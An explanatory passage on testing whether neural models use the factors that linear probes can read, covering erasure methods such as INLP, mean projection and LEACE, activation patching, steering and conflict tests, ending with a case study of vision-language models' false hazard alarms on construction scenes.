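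The angle is less reliable as a measure of harm. With the speaker labels, Llama did about 30 points worse on unmarked reviews than on marked ones, despite the tiny cosine. With shared words, the cosine was higher, at roughly 0.10 to 0.15, but the gap was smaller, at about 15 points. The probes for reviews also had only 100 training examples, and noisy weights tend to push a cosine towards zero. A low cosine may therefore mean that the shortcut is separate from the task, or that the probes estimated the directions badly.

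Singh then added a fine-tuning penalty that discourages alignment between the two directions. It lowered the cosines for capitalisation to 0.07 and 0.05 and improved accuracy without the shortcut, but it didn't help with the speaker labels. The four reported gains, for two models on capitalisation and shared words, are all exactly 10.0 points, which is an odd coincidence for separate runs. Singh also used a single random seed throughout, so the size of the benefit needs replication.

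## Testing whether the model uses a factor it retains

A linear probe can read a factor that the model doesn't use, because the probe adds a new output and the network's later layers may compute nothing like it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that linear probes on vision-language models identified items in a problem's correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

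A researcher can test whether a model uses a factor by changing the picture, changing the representation, or setting two factors in conflict and seeing which one the model follows.

### Different directions for the same factor

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers for a picture of one object. Let z be 1 for red and −1 for blue, let n be 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and let

h₁ = z and h₂ = z + n/2.

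| Object | h₁ | h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cube | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red sphere | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue cube | −1 | −0.5 |
| Blue sphere | −1 | −1.5 |

An ordinary regression probe for colour puts all its weight on h₁, which predicts z exactly. But suppose the rest of the model outputs "red" whenever h₂ is positive. The output is always correct but doesn't depend on h₁, so a researcher who sets h₁ to zero in every vector will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use colour.

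An experiment on the probe's direction can miss a factor that the model uses, but it can also suggest that the model uses one it normally ignores. Suppose the model only has to name the shape, and answers "cube" whenever h₂ − h₁ is positive. Subtracting h₁ cancels out the colour. If the researcher sets h₁ to zero, the model calls every red object a cube and every blue one a sphere. Its answers change a lot, although they didn't depend on colour before.

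### Changing the picture

Changing the picture avoids this problem because the researcher doesn't have to guess a direction. She renders a scene again with one factor altered and counts how often the model's answer changes. The matched pairs that control for proxies in probing work here too. If the answer depends on the factor across many pairs, the model uses that factor, though not necessarily through the representation she probed.

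A flip rate is hard to interpret if it mixes questions whose correct answer changes with questions whose correct answer doesn't. For questions with two possible answers, three simple models would have these flip rates:

| Model | Correct answer changes | Correct answer stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locates the objects perfectly | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh for every picture | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% |

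If half of the questions are of each kind, the perfect model and the guesser both flip 50% of the time overall.

*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* shows why this matters. It tested whether vision-language models rely on the layout of a scene or on the appearance of its objects. The researchers took 50 scenes of coloured shapes, filmed by a moving virtual camera, and made the versions with swapped colours and swapped positions described earlier. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions about every version. These are the shares of answers that differed from the answer for the original scene:

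| Question | Colours swapped | Positions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The researchers argue that a model relying on position should have a flip rate near zero when only the colours change, and they take the observed rate of 41.0% as evidence that the model relies heavily on colour. I don't think this follows, because the questions name objects by colour. One asks whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube. If a magenta cube and a cyan cube of the same size swap colours, the new picture is identical to the one produced by swapping their positions, so a model that located everything perfectly should often change its answer. If a cube and a sphere swap colours, the scene may no longer contain a magenta cube. The researchers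 could have avoided this by rewording each question so that it still referred to the same objects.

The second row is better evidence that the model makes little use of layout. After the positions change, the correct answer to a left-or-right question should change about half the time, but the model changed only 7.3% of its answers. It may have given mostly the same answers whatever the picture showed.

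The study's probes also support its conclusion less clearly than the near-perfect accuracy for colour and shape mentioned earlier suggests. At the layer the researchers report for Qwen, accuracy was 1.00 for shape but only 0.51 for colour, where guessing gives 0.125. Both scores come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, not linear probes. Ridge regression gave an R-squared of −0.09 for the x coordinate and 0.28 for z. But every object rests on the floor, and the scene description sets z to the object's radius, so the 0.28 may reflect size instead of position.

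### Erasing a factor from the representation

To remove a direction v from a representation h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property this way and measuring how much worse the model does its ordinary task. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common answer.

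In the example with red and blue objects, the first regression probe uses h₁, so the first step sets h₁ to zero. A second probe can still predict colour from h₂, with an R-squared of 0.80. Removing h₂ as well erases the colour, but also the shape.

Mean projection removes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Here the averages are (1, 1) for red and (−1, −1) for blue, so v = (2, 2). For the red cube, h · v = 5 and ‖v‖² = 8, which gives

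h′ = (1, 1.5) − (5/8)(2, 2) = (−0.25, 0.25).

The blue cube ends up at the same point, and both spheres end up at (0.25, −0.25). One step has removed the colour and kept the shape. The model that outputs "red" whenever h₂ is positive now outputs "red" for every cube and is right half the time.

No linear probe can recover the colour after this step, because red and blue objects now have the same average vector. Any weighted sum of the vector's entries has the same average for both colours, so it is uncorrelated with colour, and the best linear prediction is a constant.

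Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's final vectors. BERT's input included each word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before the intervention. Probes identified where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy and where one ends with 83%, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information improved BERT's accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the predictions apparently didn't depend on it at that stage, even though it was easy to read. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, the same removals lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Whether a model uses a factor it retains can therefore depend on the task as well as on the model.

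Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no correlation, but the phrase boundaries are a clear counterexample to the idea that a model must use any information a probe can read.

### Damage to other factors, and traces that remain

Removing hundreds of directions could hurt a model's performance regardless of what information they carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions hurts performance as much, the experiment is not evidence that the model used the property.

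Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three properties. They compared INLP with mean projection and with LEACE, a later method that comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about a property. These are BERT's accuracies in percent, with the score after removing random directions second in each cell:

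| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal. It applied more than 760 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, so little of the vectors can have remained. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions and did more damage than random removal every time, which supports the claim that BERT uses the properties. But removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much BERT relies on them.

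The random control doesn't rule out damage to correlated factors. In the invented scenes of one to five objects, those with red contain 3.5 objects on average and those without it contain 2.4. The difference between their average vectors therefore probably includes some information about number, and removing that direction could impair a model that counts objects and ignores colour. Removing a random direction would rarely do the same harm. A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing averages only between scenes with the same number of objects.

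Researchers can also give the model the erased labels and retrain its output layer. With mean projection, this raised BERT's accuracy to about 97% for all three properties, above the original 94%, so retraining must have taught the output layer to use the labels in a new way. Recovered accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the erasure removed nothing else.

Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 or −1 equally often for red objects, and always 0 for blue ones. Both classes average 0, so linear erasure has nothing to remove, but the square of that number reveals the colour exactly. Later layers that can compute squares could still use the colour. So if linear erasure doesn't change a model's answers, the model may still be using information about the factor that is encoded nonlinearly. This matters less for BERT's final vectors, because little processing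 follows them.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a cruder method for vision-language models that answer questions about diagrams. The method replaces the vectors at chosen positions with an average over all images and positions. This removes nonlinear traces of the factor too, but it also removes everything else those vectors encode about the image, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to one factor.

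### Moving and exchanging vectors

Instead of erasing a factor, a researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the representation. She then has to measure the model's answer. If she measures the probe's output, the result follows largely from arithmetic:

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v).

A probe with weights w responds whenever w · v isn't zero, even if the model ignores that direction.

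The 3D scene study has this weakness. Its researchers moved objects' vectors along the direction of a position probe, and the probe's prediction moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control direction chosen so that w · v was zero. They conclude that the model relies on the probe's direction, but they don't report any change in the model's answers in this experiment. A separate training experiment is somewhat better evidence that layout information matters. They fine-tuned Qwen with a penalty that encouraged nearby objects to have similar vectors, after removing the directions associated with appearance. This raised its accuracy on a benchmark of spatial questions from 29.3% to 35.6%. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, so this doesn't establish what the original model used.

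Activation patching copies vectors from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that patching tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas erasure tests the effect of losing information.

The result can depend on which vectors are copied. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of coloured squares and found information about their order in the vectors of image patches. Exchanging the vectors of only the patches that covered the squares did not reliably change the model's answer, but exchanging those of whole strips, including the background, did. Testing only the squares could have suggested that the model didn't use the order it had encoded.

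*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found a similar contrast when pictures conflicted with the models' priors. Replacing the vector at the last position left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, while replacing the vectors at all positions switched 60% to 84% of answers from matching the picture to matching the prior. However, replacing every vector at a layer also replaces everything that later layers receive, so this method can isolate one factor only if the two inputs differ in nothing else.

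*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports positive results for colour and shape. The researchers froze the vectors of the object a question was about, so later layers could no longer update them. This reduced the models' preference for the object's true colour or shape over the alternatives, regardless of the layer at which freezing began. The later processing of those vectors therefore contributed to the answer.

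### Setting two factors in conflict

In a conflict test, a researcher trains a model on pictures where two factors always agree and tests it on pictures where they disagree. If all training objects are red cubes or blue spheres, as in the earlier test for probes, the model's response to a red sphere shows whether it learned to use color or shape.

In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on image classifiers with six factors: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. Each picture contained one handwritten digit, which defined its shape. When no other factor predicted the answer, ResNet-18 was at least 99% accurate on every factor except texture, where it scored 62%. When shape and hue agreed throughout training, it scored 0% for shape on pictures where the two conflicted. Guessing among the three shapes would have given 33%, so the network was consistently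 following hue. It could have learned shape, but hue was enough to predict the answer in training.

When 5% of the training pictures broke the link between shape and hue, accuracy rose from 0% to 98%. Varying hue for only some of the shapes helped less. For example, if the digits 3 and 4 appeared in both red and green but every 2 was blue, the variation in 3 and 4 hardly helped the network recognise a 2 in another colour. DiagViB-6 measures only the network's answers, whereas similar experiments by Hermann and Lampinen also probed their networks' representations.

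A probe trained on the same kind of data has a preference too, and a simple model explains it. Suppose red adds a vector c to the representation and blue subtracts it, while a cube adds s and a sphere subtracts it. The average vectors for red cubes and blue spheres are c + s and −(c + s), so a simple probe that separates these averages has weights proportional to c + s. On a red sphere its output is

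(c + s) · (c − s) = ‖c‖² − ‖s‖².

The probe classifies the red sphere with the red cubes if its output is positive and with the blue spheres if it is negative. It therefore classifies the sphere by whichever factor, color or shape, shifts the representation further.

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested whether the model relies on the same features as linear probes when it is fine-tuned on data where two features agree. The researchers paired 37 features of text, such as Spanish or English and code or prose. For each pair, they trained on passages where the features agreed, for example Spanish code and English prose, and tested on Spanish prose and English code. They assigned each feature a single strength and predicted that the output would follow the stronger feature in a pair. On pairs not used to estimate the strengths, this prediction was right 96.5% of the time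 for linear probes and 92.4% for the fine-tuned model.

The probe's ranking of the features correlated only moderately with the model's (rank correlation 0.63). As the formula suggests, the probe's preferences closely followed how far each feature moved the averaged vectors. The fine-tuned model could also learn to use a single inserted word or string that barely affected that average. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probe. A probe's preference is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a model will learn from ambiguous data, but the model still needs to be tested. These experiments used text, so the correlation could differ for pictures.

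Such tests show which factors a model learns to use from a particular training set. To test which factors a finished model uses, the researcher has to keep the weights fixed and use inputs whose factors conflict, such as a blue strawberry. The retraining experiments in the previous section tested whether one factor kept another out of the representation, which is a different question.

### False alarms on construction sites

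Zhou combined probes, altered pictures and interventions to explain why vision-language models call safe construction scenes hazardous. A model might miss the worker or the excavator, fail to encode the distance between them, or encode the distance but give it too little weight.

The probes addressed the first two explanations. They detected workers and excavators almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with AUROC scores of 1.000 and 0.999. On scenes outside their training data, the probes for near and far scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL3.5-8B. The models' own hazard scores separated near from far much less well, at 0.68 and 0.63.

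When asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen answered yes in only 55% of the far scenes. A probe trained on examples can find a small pasted figure that the model fails to report.

To measure the weight given to distance, Zhou wrote the hazard score as

S = b + Δr + ε,

where r is 0 if the worker is far away and 1 if the worker is near, b is the average score of far scenes, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "hazard" if S is above zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, so distance affected its score but could not bring a typical far scene anywhere near a "safe" answer. This is a case where a model uses a factor without its answers showing it, and a flip rate alone would have missed it.

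Zhou then removed the worker from the same scenes. The table gives the share of scenes that Qwen called hazardous, together with its results on 150 of the unedited photographs that Zhou also tested, 50 of each kind:

| Scene | Edited scenes | Unedited photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excavator, no worker | 11% | 34% |
| Worker far away | 76% | 48% |
| Worker near | 85% | 98% |

In the edited scenes, adding a distant worker had a much larger effect than moving the worker closer. Zhou concludes that the false alarms come mainly from a learned association between danger and the presence of both a worker and an excavator. The unedited photographs show the opposite pattern, with an increase of 14 points for a distant worker and 50 for a near one. These photographs aren't matched, so other differences may explain the pattern, but part of the effect in the edited scenes could also come from pasting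 in a figure. Pasting in a traffic cone of the same size would test that. The 140 photographs described earlier, which all show both a worker and an excavator, fit Zhou's account better, since Qwen called 93% of the dangerous scenes and 89% of the safe ones hazardous.

Zhou intervened on Qwen to look for a part of the model that caused the false alarms. A probe could distinguish far scenes that Qwen got wrong from those it got right, with an AUROC of 0.795. But steering the model against the corresponding direction gave no useful control over these mistakes, raising the share of far scenes it called safe by only 0.3 percentage points. Removing individual neurons or groups of attention heads didn't selectively fix the false alarms either.

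Swapping the vectors at the last position of the prompt between near and far scenes reversed the difference in their hazard scores. This confirms that these vectors carry the information behind the answer, which is not very surprising, since the model computes its answer from the last of them.

Zhou steered Qwen towards "safe" only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away, which worked better than raising the threshold for a "hazard" answer. Qwen's accuracy rose from 22% to 58% on far scenes and fell from 86% to 78% on near scenes. A higher threshold with the same accuracy on near scenes would have got only 36% of far scenes right. The same method changed no answers in InternVL. The Qwen result shows that distance information could improve the model's decisions, but an external probe supplied that information. Using the probe's output directly as the answer would have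 been more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against 0.68 for the steered model.

For the edited scenes, the probes and altered pictures together are good evidence that both models encoded distance but gave it too little weight. The interventions didn't identify the direction through which distance affects the answer. On the 140 unedited photographs, the distance probe scored only 0.52, about the same as guessing. Either the probe had learned something specific to the edited pictures, or Qwen didn't encode the relevant distance in ordinary photographs. In the second case, those false alarms could have a different cause.
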